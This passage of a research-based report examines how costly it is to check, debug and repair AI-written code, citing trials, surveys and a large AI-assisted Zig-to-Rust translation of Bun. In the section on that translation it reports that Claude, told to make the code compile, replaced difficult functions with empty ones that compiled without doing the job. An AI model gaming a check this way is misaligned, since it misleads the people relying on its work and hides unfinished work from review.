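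| Drafts | Work left, judging by the tests alone | Work left, by METR's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 that passed | 0 min | 26 min |
| 11 that failed | 78 min | 48 min |
| Average of all 15 | 57 min | 42 min |

The test results leave out 104 minutes of repairs to the passing drafts and about 330 minutes of usable work in the failing ones. They therefore overstate how well the agent finished tasks but, by METR's estimates, understate how useful its drafts were. If the score counted only mergeable drafts, all 15 would look worthless, and the average work left would be 78 minutes.

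This result depends on how quickly a developer can find the faults. If finding them takes 15 minutes longer per draft than METR allowed for, the advantage over the test-based figure disappears. METR's researchers had the finished solutions beside them, so they had little searching to do.

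## Why is it slow to check and debug code one did not write?

A developer must find the faults in a draft before fixing them, and finding them can take longer than the fix itself.

### What a reviewer has to work out

A reviewer needs to know what the code is supposed to do, how it affects the rest of the program, what it leaves out, and whether anything odd is deliberate. Someone who writes the code by hand settles most of these questions while writing it, so H already includes the time this takes. A reviewer has to work out the answers from the finished code, which rarely shows why the author made a choice.

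In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate about half a million lines of Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes some faults in the translation that were very hard to see.

One bug was in code that called a library to close a channel to another program. The library finishes closing the channel slightly later and needs the channel's memory until then. But Rust automatically frees memory when the block of code that owns it ends, so the library would have kept using the memory after it was freed, then freed it again. The code compiled without errors. To find the bug, a reviewer had to know how the library behaves, which the changed lines didn't show. A second copy of Claude, which Sumner had set up as a reviewer, caught this one before the merge.

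Another fault was a limit set too low. Bun stores long file names in a list that spills over into extra blocks of memory. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the old code but only 64 in the new. That reduced the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects reached it. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether somebody chose 64 carefully. A comment did call it a placeholder, but nobody replaced it before projects reached the limit.

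The right behaviour can also be unclear. Bun's old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, while the new code crashed on it. Before fixing the crash, someone has to decide whether the old behaviour was intended or an accident that users had come to rely on. Sumner's team went back to ignoring the byte.

Missing code is often the hardest fault to notice because the reviewer has nothing on the screen to question. METR's type-alias draft had this fault because it ignored custom rules.

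### Debugging step by step

Once a developer knows something is wrong, he has to reproduce the fault, guess its cause, find the code responsible, fix it and test again. Another fault in the Bun translation shows how each step can take longer than expected.

An assertion is a check that stops a program if something that should be true is not. One assertion in Bun's old Zig code also added a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a page when a programmer edits it. The Zig code added the file in every version of the program. The Rust translation used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release versions, along with everything inside it, so those versions never added the file.

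To reproduce the fault, a developer needed a release version of Bun and a certain kind of project that used React, a library for building web pages. The debugging version worked normally. The error message referred to a React property and not to the server's records, so a natural first guess about the cause would have been wrong. The faulty line was also hard to spot because it looked almost the same as the original. The repair was probably simple, since the work only had to move outside the assertion, but a developer still had to test it in a release version.

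A developer who understands the code can make better guesses about the cause of a bug. Suppose each guess takes ten minutes to test. If half his guesses are right, he needs two on average, or 20 minutes. If only one in five is right, he needs five, or 50 minutes. Once he finds the cause, the repair may take the same time in both cases.

Programmers call this understanding a mental model, a picture of how the parts of a program work together. People who write code by hand build this model as they write. The developers in METR's study had a good model of their projects, but not of the code AI had just added.

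### Do people understand code less well when AI writes it?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial at Anthropic. They asked 52 developers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o-based AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs, because people need these skills to check what AI writes.

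Developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010), and Techzine reports that it was particularly large in debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

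The difference in completion time between the AI group and the group without AI was not statistically significant. Some participants asked the assistant up to 15 questions, and some spent over 30% of the available time writing them. The AI group had been a little faster on a warm-up task without AI, so slower programmers don't explain the result. But with only 26 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate time saving.

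Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who used AI into six groups.

| How they used AI | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
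| Had it find and fix bugs repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

The people who had AI write code and then studied it took four or five minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but their scores were more than twice as high. This suggests that developers can build a mental model of a short piece of AI code fairly quickly if they try. But each group had only a few people, and they chose how to work, so those who asked good questions might have understood the library better anyway. Similarly, the people who repeatedly asked AI to fix bugs were the slowest and learned the least, perhaps because they were struggling to begin with.

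The trial measured how well people learned a library, and nobody had to repair a flawed draft. Its results are some evidence that a developer who accepts AI code will be slower to debug it later, but they don't show how much slower. The developer might also use AI for the debugging, which the quiz didn't allow.

Other learning trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes several of them:

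- Fan and colleagues gave people ChatGPT for an essay. Their essays improved, but there was no detectable difference in what they learned.
- Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 participants and found that AI help made people do worse afterwards without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a trial of 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain was still there a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

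Using AI doesn't necessarily weaken understanding. In three of these trials, including Shen and Tamkin's, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work, although participants chose for themselves what to ask.

### Is AI code harder to work with than a colleague's?

Reading a colleague's code is slow too, for many of the same reasons. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is any worse in this respect by asking developers to extend such code written by other people. The experiment found no maintainability penalty, according to the summary by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

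If that is right, the main difficulty may be that someone else wrote the code, and AI involvement may matter little. But a null result doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the people who wrote the code with AI had a chance to fix its faults first, so a raw draft could be harder to work with. The experiment also compared two kinds of unfamiliar code. It didn't measure the difference between unfamiliar code and code a developer would have written himself, which he needs to know to decide whether to ask for a draft.

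He and colleagues also cite less favourable studies, which found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) and that developers rewrite agents' code more often.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 31,476 people selected the problems they had encountered with AI tools. About 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", 45% said debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming, and only 16% said it was hard to understand how or why the code works.

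These are opinions and don't measure how much time anybody lost. A developer could tick the box after losing one afternoon in a year. The option about debugging also left out what AI code was being compared with. Our World in Data points out that the respondents weren't a random sample of developers.

People can find AI frustrating and still save time with it. In the same survey, about 70% of those who used AI agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks. That is an opinion too, and METR's developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

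Stack Overflow's 2025 survey is also getting old. In it, 47% of respondents used AI tools daily and 31% used agents at work at all. He et al. cite the 2026 edition as finding that more than 70% use AI daily. Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use between the two surveys, so the exact increase is uncertain, but many developers now have more experience with AI, and with better models, than they did in 2025.

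### Who reviews the extra code?

When developers write more code, somebody has to review it. He et al. studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company paid for as much AI as the engineers wanted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

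The company reached its target. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer each month, 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase, since nobody randomized who used it. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which wasn't statistically significant.

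The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers didn't keep up by reading everything faster.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
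| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. A reviewer can approve a change without reading it closely, and these numbers are what we would expect if reviewers had limited time for careful reading, though some of the changes may have needed no comment. If the shares in the table and the rise in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

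Careful review also became slower. Among merged pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered sooner because more changes were merged without comments from a person.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time doesn't seem to come from authors redoing more work. Reviewers may have spent part of it working harder to understand the changes, but the study didn't record reading time, so most of it could also have been waiting.

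#### Did the extra code cause more trouble?

AI-written code apparently did not create more repair work, at least in the short term. The proportion of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount. That suggests they were busier in general, not just with repairs.

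He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as others. But across the company, the rate fell from 91% to 85%, so developers abandoned a larger share of their pull requests, unless some were still open when the data ended. Because the number of pull requests also tripled, the number left unmerged must have grown about fivefold.

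These results are evidence against the idea that AI drafts usually take more work than they save, at least in a company like this one. The reviewers were also developers, and their own output rose even as they handled twice as many reviews. If most of the new code had been faulty, colleagues would probably have undone or repaired more of it within weeks.

But the company may have saved review time by reviewing less carefully, which would leave some of the work for later. Reverts and quick fixes don't capture problems that take months to appear. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work, as Chen and Stratton's results suggested. He et al. found that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they couldn't measure what the added code was worth.

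The company was also close to ideal for AI, with unlimited access and many new projects. Using AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. This difference fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

#### Open-source projects

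In open-source projects, AI code tends to get less review than human code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public software projects for AI research. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was lower by a median of 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very productive people probably account for most of it.

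According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests also merge faster than human ones. The 20% delay at He and colleagues' company may differ from this result because it compares changes of the same size by the same author, whereas people may give agents easier jobs in open-source projects. Projects that merge some changes without review seem to choose them by risk, skipping review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Most projects rarely skip review, and agents' pull requests have been getting more of it over time.

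*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because such contributors are likely to know the code less well, so their work probably needs more checking.

### Can checking be made cheap?

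The best counterargument is that people don't have to check code by hand, because tests can run in minutes and AI can also review code. In the earlier example, an expert needed 60 minutes to do a task by hand, while prompting and waiting took 10 minutes and review took 20, so half the drafts had to succeed for him to break even. If tests cut his review time to five minutes, only a quarter have to succeed. But if he first has to spend 20 minutes writing tests he wouldn't otherwise need, the break-even success rate rises to 58%.

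Small changes also help because they are quicker to read, but AI seems to lead developers to make larger ones. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Even when developers split a large change into ten pieces, the reviewer still has to work out how the pieces fit together.

#### How Sumner checked the Bun translation

Sumner's translation is the strongest case for automatic checking. It added about a million lines of code in 11 days, too many for anyone to read carefully in that time. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others tried to find reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

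The main check was Bun's own test suite, which has over 60,000 tests and makes more than a million individual checks on Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without being translated. Sumner merged the code once all of them passed on every platform.

He also spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445, and monitored the output for most of the 11 days. He read much of the new code next to the old himself, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

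Some of this supervision was essential. At one stage, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which would have compiled without doing the job. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Before merging, he made sure the tests were running and that Claude hadn't skipped any.

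By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could still reproduce in the old one. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. This use is good evidence that the translation works well enough for everyday use, although more faults may turn up.

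Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Even if his estimate is several times too high, the AI translation clearly took less human time. The comparison is a little artificial, since he says the team would have kept fixing bugs rather than ever spend that year. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

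The job was unusually easy to check. The old program defined what the new one should do, so a reviewer who found something odd could compare it with the original. The translation went file by file, so it was hard to leave out a whole part without anyone noticing. Developers had also spent years writing the tests, and the 11 days don't include that time. Someone who asks AI for a new feature usually has no earlier version to compare it with, and the tests for it may not exist yet. Even when tests exist, they only check behaviour, and code that passes them may still not be fit to merge.

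#### When an automatic check does damage

An automatic reviewer that also edits the draft can make it worse. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had AI models answer questions about companies' financial reports, then check and revise their own answers. They divided each correct answer into the facts it had to contain. When given a general instruction to check their answers against the source, the models recovered 8.1% of the facts they had missed or got wrong, but damaged 6.7% of the ones they had got right.

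Whether this helps depends on how bad the draft is. If m is the share of facts that are missing or wrong, f the share of those that the check recovers, and d the share of correct facts that it damages, then the expected change in the share of correct facts is

mf − (1 − m)d.

This is positive only when m is above d/(f + d). At the study's average rates, that threshold is about 45%, so a general check improves an answer only if nearly half of it is wrong to begin with. If a set of drafts contains 1,000 facts and 800 are correct, the check would recover about 16 of the other 200 and damage about 54 of the 800.

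In one example, a model found the right two figures in a report but attached each to the wrong heading. The check confirmed that both figures appeared in the report but missed the mistake. A human reviewer can miss errors in the same way by checking that each part of a draft looks right but not whether the parts belong together.

Guo and colleagues got better results with a more careful method. It first estimated whether an answer was bad enough to revise, then looked for a particular kind of error and allowed only small edits. The models recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. This took 56% more computation than the general check. It also needed 910 to 6,251 practice questions with known answers for each set of tests, which few developers would have for their own work.

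The models in this study had only 8 to 24 billion parameters and did financial analysis, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current coding agents. The models also edited their own answers, with no test to detect when they had replaced a right figure with a wrong one. In the Bun translation, by contrast, separate copies of Claude looked for faults and made the corrections, and the tests could show when a correction had broken something.

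## Does a wrong draft pull its editor towards a wrong approach?

A developer who finds errors in a draft may not realize that its whole approach is wrong, and can then spend hours repairing something they should have dropped. Three psychological effects could keep them repairing it. Anchoring is the tendency for later estimates to stay close to a first answer. Fixation happens when a familiar or visible solution stops people from looking for a better one. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of the time or money already spent on it.

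### The classic experiments

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The number obviously had nothing to do with the question, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

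People also anchor on their own unfinished work. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't adjust the result enough.

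Abraham Luchins's water-jar puzzles from the 1940s demonstrate fixation. People have to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles that need this method, they get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and have to measure 20. The old method still works, but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3. Many people who have practised the long method never notice the short one, and because they get the right answer, they have no reason to look for it. A developer whose draft passes its tests may likewise have no reason to look for a simpler approach.

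In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold season tickets to a university theatre at the full price of $15 or at a random discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and both discount groups used about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this is modest evidence.

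Their questionnaires showed a much larger effect. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. If the $10 million project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students would spend the last $1 million to finish it. If the company hadn't started and could build the plane for the same amount, only 10 of 60 would go ahead.

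Other students rated the plane's chance of financial success on a 100-point scale. Those who read that the company had already invested gave it 41 on average, and those who read that it hadn't gave it 34. So people may continue with a bad project partly because past investment makes them think it is more likely to succeed. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimates caused people to continue or helped them justify the decision afterwards.

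### Do AI drafts have the same effects?

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether 28 trained pathology experts anchored on AI advice. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction shown. In each round they judged half the images under time pressure.

AI made the estimates more accurate overall. But after seeing inaccurate advice, the experts replaced correct judgements with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. On average, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence and made the errors larger but not more frequent.

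Moving towards advice is often sensible. Researchers measure the movement with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

If an expert first says 40%, the AI predicts 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that 0.5 is generally rational for well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3. But the same shift does harm when the advice is wrong. If the true figure was 40%, the expert has turned a correct answer into an error of ten percentage points.

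A pathologist can move partway towards the AI's number, which a developer can't do with a wrong diagnosis. The pathology results are therefore probably more relevant to estimates, such as how long a repair will take, than to whether people adopt a draft's approach.

AI advice may also make people less likely to recognize that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, advice lowered the share of answers in which people suspended judgement by 16 to 19 percentage points, depending on the stakes, and raised their confidence by 36 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. This could hinder someone with a puzzling bug, who often needs to start by admitting that he doesn't know the cause.

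#### Fixation among programmers

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. The researchers recorded 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved AI. They attributed 76 of those 808 to fixation, a category that included anchoring and sunk cost. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 43% of the fixation actions, compared with 29% of all actions involving AI.

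One developer pasted in ChatGPT code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept running copies of the same code until she realized the file path was wrong. Another accepted a GitHub Copilot suggestion, ran into an error, and said it "kinda threw me off" before she wrote the function herself. Zhou and colleagues classified the second case as memory bias, so the boundaries between their categories aren't always clear.

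The study had no comparison group working without AI. The researchers labelled recordings, so they may have been more likely to see an action as fixation if it led nowhere than if it worked. Developers reversed 25% of their actions, compared with 53% in an earlier study of programming without AI that used the same definition. The people and tasks were different, but the comparison doesn't suggest that AI leads developers into more dead ends.

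In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), twenty student programmers each did two tasks with Copilot and two with no outside help. With Copilot, they spent less time coming up with ideas, and their solutions to algorithm problems were more alike. But 32 of the 40 solutions written with Copilot were fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 written without it.

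If AI steered these students towards the same approach, it was usually a good one. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because the students couldn't search the web when they worked without it. It also doesn't show what happens when AI suggests the same wrong approach to everyone.

Research on visual design is mixed too. *FocusGen* (2026) cites a study in which people using AI image generators had fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. *Inkspire* (2025) describes the recent experiments as contradictory.

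#### Beginners who changed course

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave AI code that was nearly always faulty to 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students described a task in words, GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and hidden tests checked it. Students saw failing code unchanged, but the software usually replaced passing code with a version that contained a small bug.

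Students more often edited the code by hand when it had one of these small bugs, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. When the code had failed because of their own prompt, they more often rewrote the prompt, for example by adding a missing requirement or describing the task differently. One student had asked AI to reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it. He corrected the request instead of trying to turn the reversing code into sorting code.

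These students had more help than many developers do. Their instructors had warned them that the code was likely to contain mistakes. The tests also showed immediately that it had failed, whereas a wrong approach that partly works is harder to abandon.

### A training run with the wrong remedy

Suppose a researcher is training a language model and the loss, a measure of the model's errors, keeps jumping. She asks AI for a fix, and it writes code for gradient clipping, a standard remedy that caps the size of each update to the model. But a corrupted file in the training data is causing the jumps, and clipping only makes them smaller.

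Without the draft, she would check which data the model had processed just before each jump, find the bad file, remove it and restart the run. Suppose this takes six hours. With the draft, she first tests five caps, each of which takes an hour of her time, then gives up on clipping and does the six-hour diagnosis. She spends 11 hours instead of six, so her rework factor is 11/6, or about 1.8.

All three effects could have contributed. If the draft set the cap at 1, she may have tried only values near 1. Seeing the clipping code may have led her to think about caps instead of data. And after four hours of tuning, she may have been willing to spend one more so that the first four wouldn't be wasted.

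She was right to run the first test, though. Suppose she thought there was a 50% chance that clipping was the right remedy, and that if it was, each cap had a 50% chance of working. The first test then had a 25% chance of saving six hours, an average saving of 90 minutes. Each failed test makes it less likely that clipping is the right remedy.

| Test | Chance that it works | Average time saved | Time needed |
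|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25% | 90 min | 60 min |
| 2nd | 17% | 60 min | 60 min |
| 3rd | 10% | 36 min | 60 min |
| 4th | 6% | 20 min | 60 min |
| 5th | 3% | 11 min | 60 min |

The second test only breaks even, so she should have stopped after two at most. Her rework factor would then have been 8/6, or about 1.3, still above 1 because she took a reasonable gamble and lost. As a rough rule, if a task takes H hours from scratch, another hour of repair is worthwhile only while its chance of finishing the job is above 1/H, which is one in six for this task.

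The researcher could miss the stopping point if she doesn't learn from the failed tests. If she still gives every new cap a 25% chance, each test looks worth 90 minutes and she never sees a reason to stop. The smaller jumps make this mistake easier to make because they look like progress.

A sunk cost effect as large as the one Arkes and Blumer found probably wouldn't keep her going. Students in their study rated the plane's chances about a fifth higher when the company had already invested. If she overrated her chances by the same proportion, the third test would seem to save about 43 minutes, which is still less than the hour it takes.

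### What a failed draft can teach

The same tests could also have saved her time. If she had noticed that the jumps came back at the same point in the data whatever the cap, she would have known where to look. If that had shortened the diagnosis from six hours to three and a half, and she had stopped after two tests, she would have spent five and a half hours in total, for a rework factor of about 0.9.

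The draft may also have ruled out something she would have tried anyway. If she would have started with two hours of clipping tests on her own, working from scratch would have taken her eight hours, not six. Stopping after two tests would then have taken no longer than working alone, apart from the time spent on the prompt and review.

Failed drafts can reveal requirements too. In a study by Pădurean and colleagues, some students added special cases to their prompts only after code had failed the tests. A draft can also lead an editor to useful code, such as the helper function that one developer in METR's study discovered.

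Experts may be harder to mislead. One METR participant, for example, found AI more suggestible than he was. In the pathology experiment, people with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their first estimates. However, people who rely less on AI also benefit less when its advice is good.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from every kind of influence. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), 173 programmers tried to solve a coding problem and then saw an AI solution with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how much of the AI's code the programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise.

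### Why do people keep prompting and repairing?

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists three explanations for why people continue with failing projects: the project seems nearly finished, they have already invested in it, and they feel responsible for the original decision.

Quentin Anthony, one of the developers in METR's trial, thinks people lose time because models often feel so close to a solution that developers spend too long with them, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He also says models become less reliable as a chat grows longer or drifts off topic. If so, each new prompt may be less likely to fix the draft than the one before, even as the developer feels he is getting closer.

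It isn't clear whether people feel less responsible for a draft they didn't write, since they still chose to ask for it and repair it. Arkes and Blumer found only moderate support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect, so leaving the writing to AI may not make a draft much easier to drop.

Another reason is that each step is small. A developer who would never agree to spend an hour on a hopeless draft may send ten prompts that take six minutes each. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes programmers who got into loops where they tried a wrong fix from AI, had it rejected by a program that checks code against its specification, then tried to repair it and failed again. Some submitted small variations without clear reasoning.

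Trying again without thinking sometimes works. One of the professionals in Zhou and colleagues' study didn't want to deal with HTML, the language used to lay out web pages, so he pasted in code from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until he had a version that ran without errors. It took him seven minutes. After a few experiences like that, someone has a reason to send one more prompt next time, even on a task where it won't help.

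Continuing may also be less tiring than starting again. Even knowing about sunk costs may not help much, since Arkes and Blumer found the effect just as strong in students who had taken economics courses.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

#### Working alone first

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested whether starting without AI helps. They asked 393 people to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic issue. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to an AI chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none.

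People who had AI from the start wrote better essays when they had only 10 minutes, but those who began alone did better with 30. The researchers describe the 30-minute difference as a trend, so it is weaker evidence. With 30 minutes, people who began alone also remembered the documents better. Those who never had AI showed the same pattern, so the benefit probably came from spending time reading and thinking for themselves.

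The experiment didn't deliberately include wrong chatbot answers, so it doesn't directly test whether working alone first protects people from a bad draft. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* made every programmer attempt the problem before seeing the AI's solution. In pilot studies without that step, many participants simply copied the AI's code, which hints that working alone first does help. Saghi and colleagues also found more varied solutions among programmers who thought of the ideas themselves and used AI to implement or check them, but those programmers had chosen to work that way.

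Sketching a solution first takes time on every task, including those where the draft would have been fine. If a sketch takes 10 minutes and one draft in ten has the wrong approach, the sketch has to save 100 minutes on that one task to make up for the time spent on all ten. Sketching adds less time if the developer would have had to do some of that thinking anyway while reviewing the draft. In the training example, a 10-minute list of possible causes might have included corrupted data as well as clipping, and saved at least three hours of tests.

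People can anchor on their own first steps, as in the multiplication experiment, so a developer with a detailed solution in mind may reject a better one from AI. A loose sketch that lists possible approaches therefore seems safer than a single plan.

#### Asking for a plan before code

Asking AI for a plan before code can save time because a plan is quicker to read. Suppose a plan takes 5 minutes to read and the code takes 20 to review, and one draft in four has the wrong approach. Over 100 tasks, reading the plans takes 500 minutes. If the developer spots every wrong approach in the plan, he avoids 25 code reviews, which would also have taken 500 minutes. His total reading time stays the same, and he saves whatever time he would have spent repairing those 25 drafts.

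A plan helps only if the editor can tell from it that the approach is wrong. "Add gradient clipping" would have looked as reasonable in a plan as it did in code. The researcher would have learned more by asking for several possible causes and a quick way to tell them apart. A plan could also anchor her just as a draft would, because it shows her the AI's approach before she has thought of her own.

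#### Writing down a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a different remedy in *Think Before You Accept*. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions on it from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed. For example, one cited a made-up theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. All the students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

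Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who didn't accepted 65%. The students who gave reasons accepted the sound suggestions about as often as the others (86%, compared with 81%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. Of the students who did this without having to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, almost the same as the 32% in a third group that could accept everything at once.

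Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time spent deciding was about two minutes without reasons and five with them. With reasons, a student therefore spent about three more minutes and accepted roughly one fewer of the four flawed suggestions. This saves time overall if a flaw takes more than three minutes to fix. But half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If only one in eight were flawed, the same three minutes would prevent about a quarter of a flaw on average, so reasons would save time only if each flaw took more than 12 minutes to fix.

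Students also rejected some flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Eighteen turned down the made-up theory only because it contradicted or was irrelevant to their argument, and just 14 mentioned a factual problem. A student arguing the other side might have accepted it.

Tao and colleagues can't say whether giving reasons helped in itself or simply made students spend longer on each decision. They also didn't check whether the finished proposals were better.

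#### Time limits

Anthony recommends setting a firm limit on how long to spend with a model. The Decoder reports that he was one of four participants in METR's trial who were faster with AI, taking 38% less time. His result doesn't show that time limits help, because the estimates for individual developers were very uncertain and he had other habits that may have helped, such as starting new chats often and using different models for different jobs.

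There is still a good argument for his advice. Developers who set a limit in advance don't have to judge a draft's chances after an hour of work on it, when they are most likely to overrate them. The limit also caps the rework factor at 1 + L/H if they spend at most L hours on repairs before starting again and the failed draft doesn't slow the fresh start. On a six-hour task, a two-hour limit keeps the factor to 1.33 and a half-hour limit to 1.08.

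A short limit will also cut off some drafts that were about to work. One programmer in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* received a list of possible fixes that included the right one. He tried them one at a time and gave up before he reached it.

*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who received a correct solution from a chatbot but pasted it in with an extra word. The test program rejected it, so he dismissed the solution and asked for several unrelated changes. He submitted the right answer nine minutes after first receiving it, so a five-minute limit would have stopped him when the correct code was already in the chat.

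## What does a subtle error cost when it surfaces late?

A developer who gives up on a draft after half an hour at least knows that it failed. If he misses the fault, he uses the draft, and he or somebody else must deal with the consequences later.

### Why plausible drafts hide faults

People often judge work by how polished it looks. A colleague who rushed a report will probably leave spelling mistakes, inconsistent headings or a total that doesn't add up, and readers who notice them will check the rest more carefully. AI drafts rarely contain such signs, even when they answer the wrong question, so a reviewer gets no hint about where to look.

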